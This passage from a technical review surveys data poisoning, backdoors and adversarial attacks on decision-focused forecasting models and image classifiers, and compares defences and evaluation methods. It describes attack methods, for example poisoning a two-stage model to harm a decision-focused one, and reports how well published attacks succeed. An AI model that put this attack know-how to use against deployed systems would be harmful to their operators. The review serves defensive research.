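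Kinsey used MetaPoison against the network without a solver. This method, which comes from image recognition, follows two training steps on several copies of the model and averages the gradients. It barely harmed that network, and its effect on the other two models followed no clear pattern.

The attack computed through a full training run of the two-stage model worked much better. It harmed the two-stage model, and on the synthetic task it also harmed the decision-focused model trained on the same poisoned data. On the portfolio task, it often harmed the decision-focused model too, but inconsistently. Adding constraints to the decision problem changed the attack's strength, with no simple trend.

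Attacking the decision-focused model directly was unreliable, and Kinsey considers the computation prohibitive in many settings. On the portfolio task, a larger budget often led to a weaker attack. A larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does, so the search must have failed. The difficulty of attacking decision-focused models directly is therefore not evidence that they are robust. An attacker can avoid it by poisoning a two-stage model on the same data, which takes far less computation.

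When the direct attack on the portfolio model succeeded, it did more harm on average than the attack on the two-stage model. Kinsey attributes most of the difference to the decision-focused model's better performance before the attack, which meant its performance could fall further. All the results are averages over five runs, and the attacker knew the training data and the learning method. An outsider who could alter only some of the records would probably do less harm.

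### When worst-case training still protects

Ordinary adversarial training assumes that the training data are clean, but it can help even when they are not. Tao and colleagues (2021) used it against poisoning that aims to make a model worse on all data. Their argument is that the worst-case loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the loss on clean data, provided the poison stays within the training budget:

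1. The archive contains x + η instead of the true input x, and ‖η‖ is at most ε.
2. Worst-case training considers every perturbation δ of the archived input with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. One of these is −η, which restores x.
3. The worst-case loss at the archived input is therefore at least as large as the loss at x. This is true for every example and every θ, so it is also true of the averages.

None of these steps depends on the loss being a classification loss, so the argument survives when regret or decision cost replaces it. But the bound covers only the loss used in training. Suppose the attacker has inflated every archived report by 1, while the recorded demands and today's reports are correct. With ε = 1, the company learns these margins:

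| Training | Margin b | Daily cost with correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with any of the losses | −1 | 9 |
| Worst-case squared error | −1 | 9 |
| Worst-case combined loss, λ_f = 1 | −0.43 | 3.86 |
| Worst-case decision cost | −0.20 | 1.80 |

The guarantee from worst-case training on squared error holds, since the squared error on correct reports is 1, which equals the bound. The company still pays 9 because the error is a shortage. Worst-case training on decision cost guarantees that the company pays at most 1.80.

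Training for the guarantee can lead to a higher daily cost than ordinary training. If the attacker had deflated the archived reports instead, ordinary training would give a margin of 1 and a daily cost of 1, while worst-case training on decision cost would give 1.80 for both. The guarantee also depends on how large an attack the training allows for. If the attacker inflates the reports by 2 and training allows for only 1, the company pays 10.80.

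For larger models, the search for the worst perturbation is the weak point, because the bound requires the true maximum and a gradient attack can miss it. When the decision problem is linear, the regret has no useful gradient for the search. SPO+ could replace the regret without losing the bound, but the search would still have to find the true maximum of SPO+.

### False outcomes

The argument also applies to false outcomes if training searches over outcomes instead of inputs. If every recorded demand is within r of the true demand, a search for the worst case among all demands within r of the recorded one includes the true one. The worst-case regret loss of Yamao and colleagues has this property, although they designed it for recording errors.

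In 2023, Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, analysed a closely related loss. Their adversary shifts the true outcome after training, when the decision-maker has already acted, and they contrast this with poisoning. They model it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The learner commits to a forecast ŷ and so to a decision u(ŷ). The adversary then picks the shift e*, of length at most r, that makes this decision most costly. They compare two ways of preparing for it:

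robust decision-focused learning: minimise J(u(ŷ), y + e*)

robust two-stage learning: minimise ‖ŷ − (y + e*)‖²

They measure each method by its excess cost, which is the cost after the worst shift minus the cost of the best decision at the unshifted outcome. If the model can output any forecast for any example, then

0 ≤ excess (decision-focused) ≤ excess (two-stage) ≤ 2L‖ŷ − y‖ + Lr

where ŷ is the two-stage forecast, and L is the most that the cost can change per unit of change in the outcome or the decision. The middle inequality follows directly from the definitions, because robust decision-focused learning minimises the worst-case cost and two-stage learning does not.

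The paper argues that the decision-focused method can be strictly better because the robust two-stage method would predict the true outcome, but in the ordering example it would not. With a true demand of 10 and r = 1, the adversary responds to a forecast of 10 by raising demand to 11, so a forecast closer to 11 has a smaller error. This holds until the forecast reaches 10.8, where the adversary is indifferent between raising and lowering demand. The two-stage method therefore ends just below 10.8, the order that the decision-focused method picks. Both have an excess cost of about 1.8, far below the upper bound of 23.4.

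Under a second theorem, preparing for shifts can reduce the worst cost only if the objective is asymmetric around the best decision. For example, a company with equal costs for shortage and surplus would gain nothing from a margin. The theorem also assumes a saddle-shaped objective, which the researchers did not enforce in their experiments.

They tested four tasks with 30 runs each, using models too simple to fit the data perfectly. Two of the tasks had asymmetric objectives: ordering hospital beds, where a shortage is much worse than a surplus, and choosing the most useful of several resources. On both, even ordinary decision-focused learning beat robust two-stage learning. Making decision-focused learning robust significantly improved bed orders when the shifts were large (r of 3 to 5), and it made results on the resource task more consistent.

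The other two objectives were symmetric. Robust training made little difference in allocating an advertising budget, as the theory predicts, but it improved portfolio choices, which the theory does not explain. The main comparison used the same r in training and testing. In further tests, robust decision-focused learning sometimes did worse than robust two-stage learning when it was trained for larger shifts than occurred.

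### Training on simulated poisons

A bound on the average loss gives little protection on a single day chosen by an attacker. An average loss of 1.80 over 1,000 days could come from a loss of 1,800 on one day and zero on the others. *Targeted* poisoning exploits this by corrupting the model's output for one input while leaving its other outputs almost unchanged.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to such attacks. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target, so the program invents new targets throughout training:

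1. Split each small batch of training images at random into "poisons" and "targets".
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the poisons slightly, so that training on them would push the model towards the wrong label for the targets. The program takes 5 attack steps, compared with 250 in the original attack.
4. Train the model on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their original labels.

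The fourth step trains the model to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons. The simulated attack uses the current model, so it does not need to repeat the whole training run.

In 2021, this defence greatly reduced the success of several published attacks on CIFAR10 photographs. The attackers knew the defence and adapted to it where possible:

| Attack | Part of the model trained on poisoned data | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
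|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | whole network | 70% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | whole network | 90% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs | last layer | 100% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | last layer | 56% | 25% |

Against Bullseye Polytope, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 92.0% to 88.6% and made training take about five times as long. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the attack's success to 5%, but accuracy fell to 77.8% or lower. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better than either, stopping every attack and keeping accuracy at 91.3% or higher. However, this attack is especially easy to filter, and the researchers gave the filters the exact number of poisoned images.

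Training against a stronger simulated attack did not always give a better defence. Against a backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard patch, training on optimised patches reduced the attack's success rate only from 70% to 63%, while training on random patches cut from other images reduced it to 26%. Kinsey's 2024 literature review also cites evidence that making a model more robust to prediction-time attacks can make it less robust to backdoors.

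Only experiments support the use of simulated poisons, so there is no theorem to extend to regret. The procedure could be extended, but the program would need another way to decide where to push the model, because a forecast has no wrong label to push it toward. The program could use the gradient of the target's regret, but this gradient can be zero, as in prediction-time attacks. Pushing the model toward a chosen harmful forecast, like the flipped price profile in the attack on the simulated factory, would avoid this problem. The results on images are a poor guide to how well this would work, because MetaPoison succeeded in 70% of attempts on undefended image classifiers but had little effect on Kinsey's network.

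### Removing suspicious records

A designer can try to reduce the influence of bad records instead of simulating an attack. Jagielski and colleagues (2018) proposed trimmed regression for poisoned data. The program fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

In the ordering example with demand lowered by 10 on 15% of days, the first squared-error fit gives a margin of −1.5. The genuine records then have errors of 1.5 and the false ones 8.5. Trimming 15% of the records removes the false ones and returns the margin to zero. Trimming doesn't help if the attacker has inflated every report by 1, because all the records fit a margin of −1 perfectly.

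Trimming also removes records based on their prediction error, which can be a poor measure of harm, as in the two-hour battery example. An attacker who knows the rule can keep each false record's error just small enough to avoid removal. Geiping and colleagues raise this objection to filters in general, because an attacker can design poisoned records to look harmless on any measure a filter uses.

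### Losses that allow for noisy costs

In 2024, Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, changed the loss instead of the data. They were concerned with random noise and small samples, not with an attacker. When costs are noisy, the decision that was best on a recorded day may not be the best on average for days of that kind. Training on regret then teaches the model to copy the accidents of the record. They proposed three alternatives:

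- The *robust optimisation* loss compares the model's decision with the one that has the lowest worst-case cost when the recorded costs may be wrong by a set percentage.
- The *top-k* loss compares it with the average of the k best decisions.
- The *nearest-neighbour* loss averages the regret over the k most similar training examples, after moving their costs part of the way towards the recorded ones.

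The first two change only the regret term that doesn't depend on the model, so they leave the true gradient unchanged. But they do affect training through surrogates such as SPO+, whose gradients use the best decision directly.

The researchers tested the losses with two surrogates on shortest-path and travelling-salesperson problems at three noise levels. With 100 training examples, the new losses had significantly lower regret than the ordinary loss in 24 of 36 comparisons, and never significantly higher. With 1,000 examples, they were better in 13 and worse in 4, and three of those four were on shortest-path problems without noise. On scheduling with real energy prices, the only two significant differences favoured the new losses. The nearest-neighbour loss was generally the most effective. Training took no longer per pass, because the extra decision problems can be solved beforehand.

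These results don't extend to deliberate poisoning. Averaging ten independent errors reduces the variance to a tenth of that of a single error, but errors in the same direction don't cancel. If an attacker raises the cost of one road by 1 on ten similar days, the road's average cost over those days also rises by 1.

### Judging records by their effect on decisions

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, give each training record a weight based on how it affects decisions. Their method applies to linear decision problems and needs a small set of records known to be clean.

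The best plan for a linear problem is at a corner of the feasible set. The *reduced cost* of a neighbouring corner is the predicted extra cost per unit of moving towards it, so the current corner is best as long as no reduced cost is negative. Suppose an operator can sell one charge in either of two hours, and the forecast values are 2.8 and 3.0. Switching to the first hour has a reduced cost of 0.2. A false record that raises both forecasts by 1 leaves the reduced cost at 0.2, so the operator still picks the second hour. A false record that raises only the first forecast by 0.3 changes the reduced cost to −0.1, and the operator picks the wrong hour.

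An *influence function* estimates how the fitted model would change if one training record had slightly more weight. Applied to the reduced cost on a clean day, it gives the *reduced-cost influence function* (RCIF). For a linear model trained on squared error, this is

RCIF = −(dᵀrⱼ) × κ

where rⱼ is the model's error on training record j, d is the direction from the current corner to the neighbouring one, and κ measures how similar the inputs of the two days are.

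For each clean day, the program finds the neighbouring corner that the current plan is closest to switching to. If the plan is correct, records that make this switch less likely get high scores. If the plan is wrong, the program picks a switch that is better under the true costs, and records that make that switch more likely get high scores. The program averages each record's scores over the clean days, gives high-scoring records more weight and refits the model. It can repeat these steps several times.

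In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the costs in 20% of the training records for the first task in the table and 30% for the other two. The figures are average regret over 100 runs:

| Training method | Shortest path, linear model | Random linear problem | Shortest path, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.003 | 0.356 | 1.432 |
| Clean set only | 0.999 | 0.418 | 1.421 |
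| Weights from SPO+ influence | 0.956 | 0.351 | 1.463 |
| RCIF weights, one round | 0.983 | 0.353 | 1.396 |
| RCIF weights, five rounds | 0.944 | 0.345 | 1.451 |
| No corrupted records | 0.851 | 0.279 | 1.345 |

On the first task, five rounds of RCIF weighting undid 39% of the damage from the noise, compared with about 30% for weights based on SPO+. With the neural network, five rounds led to higher regret than equal weights, and a single round worked best. The researchers suggest that influence functions are less accurate for nonlinear models and that the errors build up from round to round.

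The size of the clean set also matters. In another shortest-path test, with 500 training records, five rounds did worse than equal weights when there were only 5 or 10 clean records, about the same with 20, and better with 50 or more. When half the training records were corrupted, it was better to discard the whole training set and train on 100 clean records. Geiping and colleagues designed their defence to work without a clean set, because an operator whose data pipeline has been breached may not know which records to trust.

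Zhang and colleagues prove that a corrupted record is likely to score lower than its clean version would, under conditions that include a suitable alignment between the corruption and the clean days. The proof assumes that the direction of the corruption doesn't depend on the clean set or the fitted model, but an attacker solving the bilevel problem would choose the direction for its effect on the fitted model. The researchers also consider an adversary who changes each corrupted record just enough to alter its best decision, a case they call particularly challenging for influence-based methods. Even that adversary treats each record separately, whereas Kinsey's attacker coordinates changes across the whole archive.

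## When the decision term helps and when it hurts

Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, attacked ten decision-focused methods and a forecaster trained on squared error. All the models were trained on clean data, so the results show how robust decision-focused training is without adversarial training.

Both of Farhat's attacks take a single step:

altered input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

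Each attack moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The prediction attack uses forecast error as the loss, and the decision attack uses regret. Regret often has no useful gradient, so Farhat replaced it with the surrogate that each method used in training. The values of ε were 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15.

The models faced three tasks. In a knapsack problem built from Irish electricity prices, a linear model values 48 half-hours and a solver picks the best set that fits a capacity of 60 or 120. In a synthetic portfolio problem, a linear model predicts asset returns that depend on the features in a nearly linear way (degree 1) or a strongly curved one (degree 16). In the third task, an image network predicts the cost of crossing each square of a map from the game Warcraft, and the solver finds the cheapest path. The table lists the methods that changed least under attack, averaged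 over ten runs:

| Task | Steadiest decisions | Steadiest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, capacity 120 | QPTL, DBB, IMLE, squared error | Fenchel-Young, listwise, pairwise, MAP |
| Knapsack, capacity 60 | DBB, IMLE | Fenchel-Young, listwise, pairwise, MAP |
| Portfolio, degree 1 | DBB, IMLE, Fenchel-Young | Fenchel-Young, MAP |
| Portfolio, degree 16 | Fenchel-Young, listwise | Fenchel-Young, listwise, MAP |
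| Warcraft, both map sizes | SPO+, DBB, IMLE | Fenchel-Young, MAP |

The names stand for different ways of getting a gradient through the solver. DBB and IMLE, which have the steadiest decisions in most rows, compare the solver's plans at slightly different costs. When those plans are the same, the estimated gradient is zero and the decision attack leaves the input unchanged. Some of their apparent robustness may therefore come from the attack failing, although they also held up against the prediction attack.

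A model's decisions can worsen under attack even when its forecasts barely move. On the Warcraft maps, MAP's forecasts were among the steadiest, but its decisions worsened most under both attacks. How far the forecasts move is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because it depends on their scale. Liu notes that in linear decision problems, multiplying every forecast by the same positive number never changes the decision. Dividing all of a model's forecasts by ten would therefore leave its decisions the same, but the forecasts would move only a tenth as far under the same attack.

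### Do accurate forecasts make robust decisions?

Farhat hypothesizes that a decision-trained model is robust when it both finds the best decisions and makes forecasts close to the true values. Models that reach good decisions through unrealistic forecasts should be easier to attack.

The comparison between tasks is consistent with this. Forecast errors were large in the knapsack problem, where decisions were sensitive to attack, and small in the other two tasks, where decisions were robust. The MAP result is also consistent, since MAP had the largest forecast errors on the Warcraft maps. But the tasks also differ in their features, networks and decision problems, and the same ε can be a large change in one task and a small change in another. Farhat calls the relationship highly correlated but does not report a correlation within any task.

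Squared-error training directly optimizes forecast accuracy, so on this hypothesis it should have ranked near the top in all six settings. It was among the best in only one, even though it was tested only against the prediction attack. Farhat left it out of the decision attack because it has no decision surrogate, but an attacker could have used one from another method, such as SPO+.

In the knapsack experiments, models with low regret on clean data were the most robust to the prediction attack and the least robust to the decision attack. Models with high regret showed the opposite pattern. Farhat suggests that the decision attack has little to exploit in a model that identifies the best decision poorly. A simpler possibility is that regret has less room to increase when it is already high.

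The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive at best. If the hypothesis is right, a positive prediction weight λ_f should help, since it pulls forecasts towards the truth. Farhat did not vary such a weight in any of the methods.

### Limited capacity and unequal costs

The decision term should matter most when the model has to make some errors and those errors differ in cost. An operator has to match demand in two hours, and the true demands are 0 and 2. A very limited forecaster can output only one number for both hours, and an attacker can shift that number by up to 0.5. The last two columns show the operator's worst regret after adversarial training with each loss:

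| Forecaster | Cost of a squared unit of error in each hour | Squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for both hours | 1 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One number for both hours | 9 and 1 | 20.5 | 6.1 |
| Separate numbers | 9 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Minimizing squared error puts the single forecast halfway between the two demands, at 1. Minimizing regret puts it at 0.2, close to the demand in the expensive hour. If the costs are equal, or the model can forecast each hour separately, the two losses give the same forecasts.

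The clearest experimental evidence for this comes from image classification. In Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, the designer fills in a *cost matrix* C, whose entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker makes an image of class j look like class k. An entry of zero means that nobody minds. Training minimises

average classification loss on clean images + w × Σ_j average over images of class j of log(1 + Σ_k C_jk exp(−m_k))

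Here m_k is a lower bound on the correct class's lead over class k under every permitted perturbation. If m_k is 2 and only one class is costly, raising its cost from 1 to 10 raises the penalty from 0.13 to 0.86. Like the combined loss, this objective adds a cost-weighted term to an ordinary prediction loss, but here only the cost-weighted term involves the attacker.

Zhang and Evans compared this in 2018 with robust training that treats all mistakes alike. The figures are the share of relevant handwritten digits for which the model could not rule out a costly mistake:

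| Costly mistakes | Nonzero entries, out of 90 | All mistakes alike | Cost-sensitive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 94% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
| The ten easiest to cause | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
| Odd digit read as any other | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 31% |

The gain grew with the strength of the attack. It was also generally larger when fewer mistakes counted as harmful. Zhang and Evans argue that ordinary robust training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent mistakes that don't matter. The ordinary error rate on clean digits was 3.0% to 3.4%, compared with 3.4% for the standard method.

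On CIFAR10, the share of frogs at risk of being mistaken for birds fell from 19.9% to 1.2%. The average penalty fell by only 26% in a task that penalised every mistake about a vehicle, but penalised calling it an animal ten times as much as calling it another vehicle. The error rate on clean images also fell, from 31.8% to between 24.8% and 31.6%, depending on the task.

The comparison somewhat favors the cost matrix. The standard method had no separate loss on clean images and no weight w to tune, while Zhang and Evans chose the best w for each task on validation data. These differences, rather than the costs, may explain the drop in clean errors. But they are harder to credit for the pattern in the last column, because every cost-sensitive model had the separate loss on clean images.

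Zhang and Evans found that classifiers trained on unequal costs but without attacks were ineffective against an attacker. The load forecaster in E2E-AT that was trained on dispatch cost alone had a similar weakness.

Their guarantees were feasible only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to deep networks and medical images. Their classifier adds random noise of size σ to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class wins with probability p and its closest rival has probability q, no perturbation shorter than

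σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the cost-sensitive version, q is the probability of the likeliest *costly* class. Suppose σ = 0.5, the correct class has probability 0.70, a harmless mistake 0.25 and a costly one 0.05. The answer is then certain not to change within a distance of 0.30, and certain not to change to the costly class within 0.54.

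That second distance is larger even for the same model, so comparing one model's cost-sensitive robustness with another's ordinary robustness would be misleading. Xin and colleagues also train for the larger distance, and they report better certified robustness than earlier methods while largely maintaining overall accuracy.

### Failures without an attacker

There are reasons to train on decisions besides limited capacity. Liu (2026) separates the cases by how the unknown quantity enters the decision problem. If it enters only as linear costs, and the limits on the decision are known, the solver needs only the average cost for the given inputs. Squared error trains a model to predict this average, so a sufficiently flexible model with plenty of data gains nothing from a decision loss.

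With other costs, even a perfect forecast of the average can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a company's demand is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20 units, each missing unit costs 9, and each surplus unit costs 1. Ordering 10 units, the average demand, has an expected cost of 25. Ordering 18, which covers demand 90% of the time, has an expected cost of 9. More data or a larger network would not close this gap, but training with a decision loss would, and so would giving the solver the whole distribution instead of its average.

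Uncertain limits cause a similar problem, because a plan that is feasible under average conditions may be impossible under many of the conditions that actually occur. Liu cites cases with several products in which no single forecast leads to the best order, whatever loss is used to train the model. The model then has to predict a distribution.

Liu also gives a bound that carries over to attacks. For linear costs, regret is at most the length of the forecast error times the largest distance between two permitted decisions. So if adversarial training on squared error keeps the error small, it also limits the regret. But the bound can be loose. For an operator who sells a single charge in one of two hours, an error of length 1 gives a bound of 1.41, but if the hours are worth 2.5 and 3, the regret can't exceed 0.5.

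### Passing cases to experts

In *learning to defer*, a system decides for each case whether to answer it itself or pass it to a human expert. An attacker can alter the input so that the case goes to the wrong decision-maker. A decision term suits this setting because the harm depends on who handles the case.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains only the router, which assigns cases to a model and experts that are already fixed. Its loss gives each option a weight equal to the total cost of all the other options, and adds that weight if some permitted perturbation could steer the case away from the option. Suppose the model would cost 5 on a case, expert A would cost 1 and expert B would cost 2. The weights are then 3, 7 and 6, so the largest penalty is for steering the case away from expert A, the best choice. When there is no attack, subtracting a constant,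 here 8, makes the loss equal to the actual cost. If the router picks A, the loss is 3 + 6 − 8 = 1.

Under attack, the loss is an upper bound on the cost from a single attack, because each option gets its own worst perturbation. If each option has a perturbation that could drive the case away from it, the loss is 8, although no single attack can cause a cost above 5. The costs are computed on the clean input, so this loss covers attacks on the routing but not on the model's own answer.

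*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to systems that train the model and the router together, for classification and regression. The paper proves that its surrogate losses are consistent, so minimising them also minimises the true loss in the limit. In the experiments, the method improved robustness and preserved performance on clean data. To attribute these results to the costs, one would also need to compare it with a router trained against the same attacks with equal weights.

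### Wrong costs

A decision term can protect against the wrong thing if its costs are wrong. How wrong they have to be is easy to check in the ordering example, where an attacker can shift the demand report by up to 1. The company trained for a cost of 9 per missing unit and has a margin of 0.80, and a surplus unit does cost 1. The table shows its worst cost if a missing unit turns out to cost less than expected:

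| True cost of a missing unit | Squared error (no margin) | Trained for a cost of 9 | Trained for the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

The assumed cost can be up to five times too high before the company would have been better off with squared error. Rough estimates are good enough here, provided they correctly identify which of the two costs is larger. If the two costs are swapped, the margin is seriously harmful.

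Designers can also misjudge what the attacker wants. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, studied fraud detection and similar tasks, in which an attacker spends money to change an input and earns money if the change works. An attacker who wants at least $50 profit would spend up to $150 to get a $200 transaction past the detector, and up to $1,950 for a $2,000 one. A defence that assumes the same budget for every transaction therefore overprotects small transactions or underprotects large ones.

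In experiments on three datasets, Kireev and colleagues (2023) found that defences which assumed the same attack budget for every example sometimes made models less robust to attackers who valued some examples more than others. Defences built for profit-seeking attackers worked well both against attackers with equal budgets and against those who valued examples differently. This supports including money in the attacker's problem, though they did so through the budget rather than the decision cost.

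Errors in estimating the attacker's costs are also easier to guard against than errors in estimating decision costs. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attacks when they are cheap also withstands them when they are expensive. Errors in decision costs do harm in either direction. A company that overestimates the cost of a shortage wastes money on surplus stock, and one that underestimates it stocks too little.

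### Other uses for the forecast

Changing the decision after training has much the same effect as getting the costs wrong. In the tests of PEAR and of network interdiction, decision-trained models did badly when the routes or constraints changed. A cost matrix has the same weakness, because a zero entry removes the corresponding mistake from the robust part of the loss. If attackers later find a use for that mistake, any protection the model has against it will be accidental.

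Training on one user's regret can also hurt others who use the same forecast. Suppose a second operator uses the forecaster that can output only one number for two hours, and has the opposite priorities, so that errors have a weight of 1 in the first hour and 9 in the second. Training on the first operator's regret gives a worst regret of 6.1 for the first operator and 47.7 for the second, while training on squared error gives 20.5 for both.

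In this case, squared error is the right decision loss. The sum of the two regrets is 10 times the squared error, because the regret matrices diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 9) add up to diag(10, 10). More generally, a designer who knows all the users can train on the sum of their regrets. If some users are unknown and there is no reason to think they care about one kind of error more than another, λ_f‖e‖² is a reasonable stand-in for their regrets.

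In E2E-AT, adding attacks to training raised the clean cost far more than the choice of loss did. Clean performance is therefore a weaker objection to the decision term than it seems, and the clean weight deserves more attention here. The margin in the ordering example still costs the company money on days without an attack. If the goal on clean days is accuracy itself, a decision term can only hurt.

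### False robustness

A model can look robust because the attack on it failed. This is likely when the attack targets regret and the decision is a choice among a few plans, because the gradient of regret is then zero almost everywhere. An attacker who is unsure of the true costs cannot fix this by averaging over possible outcomes, since Liu shows that expected regret also has zero gradient almost everywhere.

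Suppose an operator can sell a charge in one of two hours, worth 2.5 and 3. The forecast would be correct, but an attacker can move each value by up to 0.3. Raising the first to 2.8 and lowering the second to 2.7 makes the operator choose the wrong hour. The table shows how often different searches find such an attack from a single random starting point:

| Search | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Follow the gradient of regret | 1.4% |
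| Pick a random perturbation | 1.4% |
| Follow the gradient of SPO+ | 17% |
| Follow the gradient of squared error | 25% |
| Make the other hour look better | 100% |

The regret gradient adds nothing to the random start. SPO+ is also flat when the predicted gap between the hours is at least half the true gap, so it works only from starting points that already bring the forecasts close together. Squared error has a slope everywhere except at the correct forecast, but it can lead to any of four corners, and three of them leave the decision unchanged.

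The last search picks a rival plan and changes the forecasts to favour that plan, so the gradient with respect to the forecasts never vanishes. Zhang and Evans check every costly class in the same way. When there are too many possible plans to try them all, the attacker can try the few that would cost the most.

The example suggests several checks before anyone calls a decision-trained model robust:

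- Attack a surrogate as well as the regret, and include attacks towards particular bad plans. Score every result by its true regret.
- Start from many random points. With squared error, ten starts reduce the chance of missing the attack in the example from 75% to about 6%.
- Search without gradients. In the example, 100 random perturbations would find the attack about three times in four, but this becomes much harder with more inputs.
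- Compute the exact worst case on a small sample, as E2E-AT did for its dispatch problem, and compare it with what the other searches found.

Attacks made for one model should also be tested on the others. If a decision-trained model withstands an attack based on its own gradient but fails under one made for the squared-error model, its gradient was a poor guide for finding damaging attacks. Another clear sign of a failed search is that a larger budget produces a weaker attack, as in Kinsey's poisoning experiments.

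Flat regret is not the only cause. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) attacks forecasters whose squared error is smooth. One attack takes small gradient steps until a detector would notice. The other has no access to the model and simply rescales the recent history by as much as the detector should allow. The table gives the average absolute error of forecasters that had no adversarial training:

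| Data | No attack | Gradient attack | Rescaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

The gradient attack alone would suggest that the births forecaster is almost impossible to disturb. The river forecaster's error is even smaller under the gradient attack than with no attack, which should not happen if both figures cover the same days and the attack works.

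### Adversarial training on prediction error alone

A designer who is unsure of the decision can leave it out of the loss and train against attacks on the forecast. Xu and Teng (2023) did this in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* for an attacker who blocks inputs, which takes less work than falsifying them. Their network forecasts a city's hourly load from the calendar and six weather readings. The attacker can block any of the weather readings, and the operator fills the gaps with zeros or averages.

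Xu and Teng found the exact worst case with a mixed-integer program. Six readings give only 64 combinations to block, so a program could also try them all. Their training loss is the equally weighted sum of the squared errors on clean data, on the attack that raises the forecast most, and on the attack that lowers it most.

In 2023, this training generally more than halved the shift in the forecast under attack, which is the distance between the attacked forecast and the same model's clean forecast. Halving this shift doesn't necessarily halve the error relative to the true load. The average error on clean test data rose from 6.07% to 6.88% with average values and 6.95% with zeros, an increase of less than one percentage point but about a seventh of the original error.

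Weighting the two attack terms is also a simple way to account for costs. Xu and Teng suggest unequal weights to balance attacks of unequal strength. An operator for whom shortages are nine times as expensive as surpluses could instead give more weight to the attack that lowers the forecast, which requires no solver in the training loop.

The 2026 work on state-space forecasters also trains against attacks on squared error, with less effect:

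| Data | Clean error, before and after | Error under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.6 → 7.4 | 12.1 → 10.1 |
| Births | 379 → 366 | 380 → 367 |

Errors under attack fell by 3% to 16%. Errors on clean data also fell, except for traffic, and on an electricity dataset they fell from 48.2 to 46.4. The researchers attribute this to reduced overfitting. But for river flow, the attack added 1.4 to the error before adversarial training and 2.8 after it, so the forecaster became more accurate but no less sensitive to the attack. Extra training on clean data might have done the same, but the study doesn't include that comparison. For these three datasets, it also reports the more damaging rescaling attack only on forecasters without adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the training would help against that attack.

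### Runs that would isolate the decision term

The decision cost can enter adversarial training in two places, the attacker's objective and the forecaster's loss, and an experiment that changes both at once can't show which one helped. Two of the examples give different answers. The table shows the worst regret after training with each combination, assuming small training steps:

| Attacker maximises | Forecaster minimises | One number for two hours | Ordering example |
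|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Squared error | 20.5 | 9 |
| Squared error | Decision cost | 13.6 | about 9 |
| Decision cost | Squared error | 10.0 | about 1.8 |
| Decision cost | Decision cost | 6.1 | 1.8 |

In the ordering example, the whole benefit comes from changing the attacker's objective. Once the attacker targets the company's costs, it keeps deflating the report until the margin reaches 0.80, and the company can learn that margin by training on squared error alone. In the two-hour example, changing either the attacker's or the company's objective helps, and changing both helps most.

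A convincing experiment would need all four combinations, plus:

- the combined loss at several values of λ_f, with the attack's strength held fixed, to show what the prediction term adds;
- both losses without attacks, to show how much decision training achieves by itself;
- both losses with random noise as large as the attacks, to show whether a deliberate attacker is necessary;
- the same tuning effort and enough repeated runs for every method, since the differences between decision-focused methods are often smaller than the variation between runs.

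The comparison should then test every model on the same attacks, including some that none of them trained against, and report clean cost, attacked cost and forecast error separately. A second test with altered costs or limits would show how much of the advantage remains when the decision problem changes.

E2E-AT comes closest, because it compares the first and last rows of the table. The work on robots that steer by camera covers only the third row.
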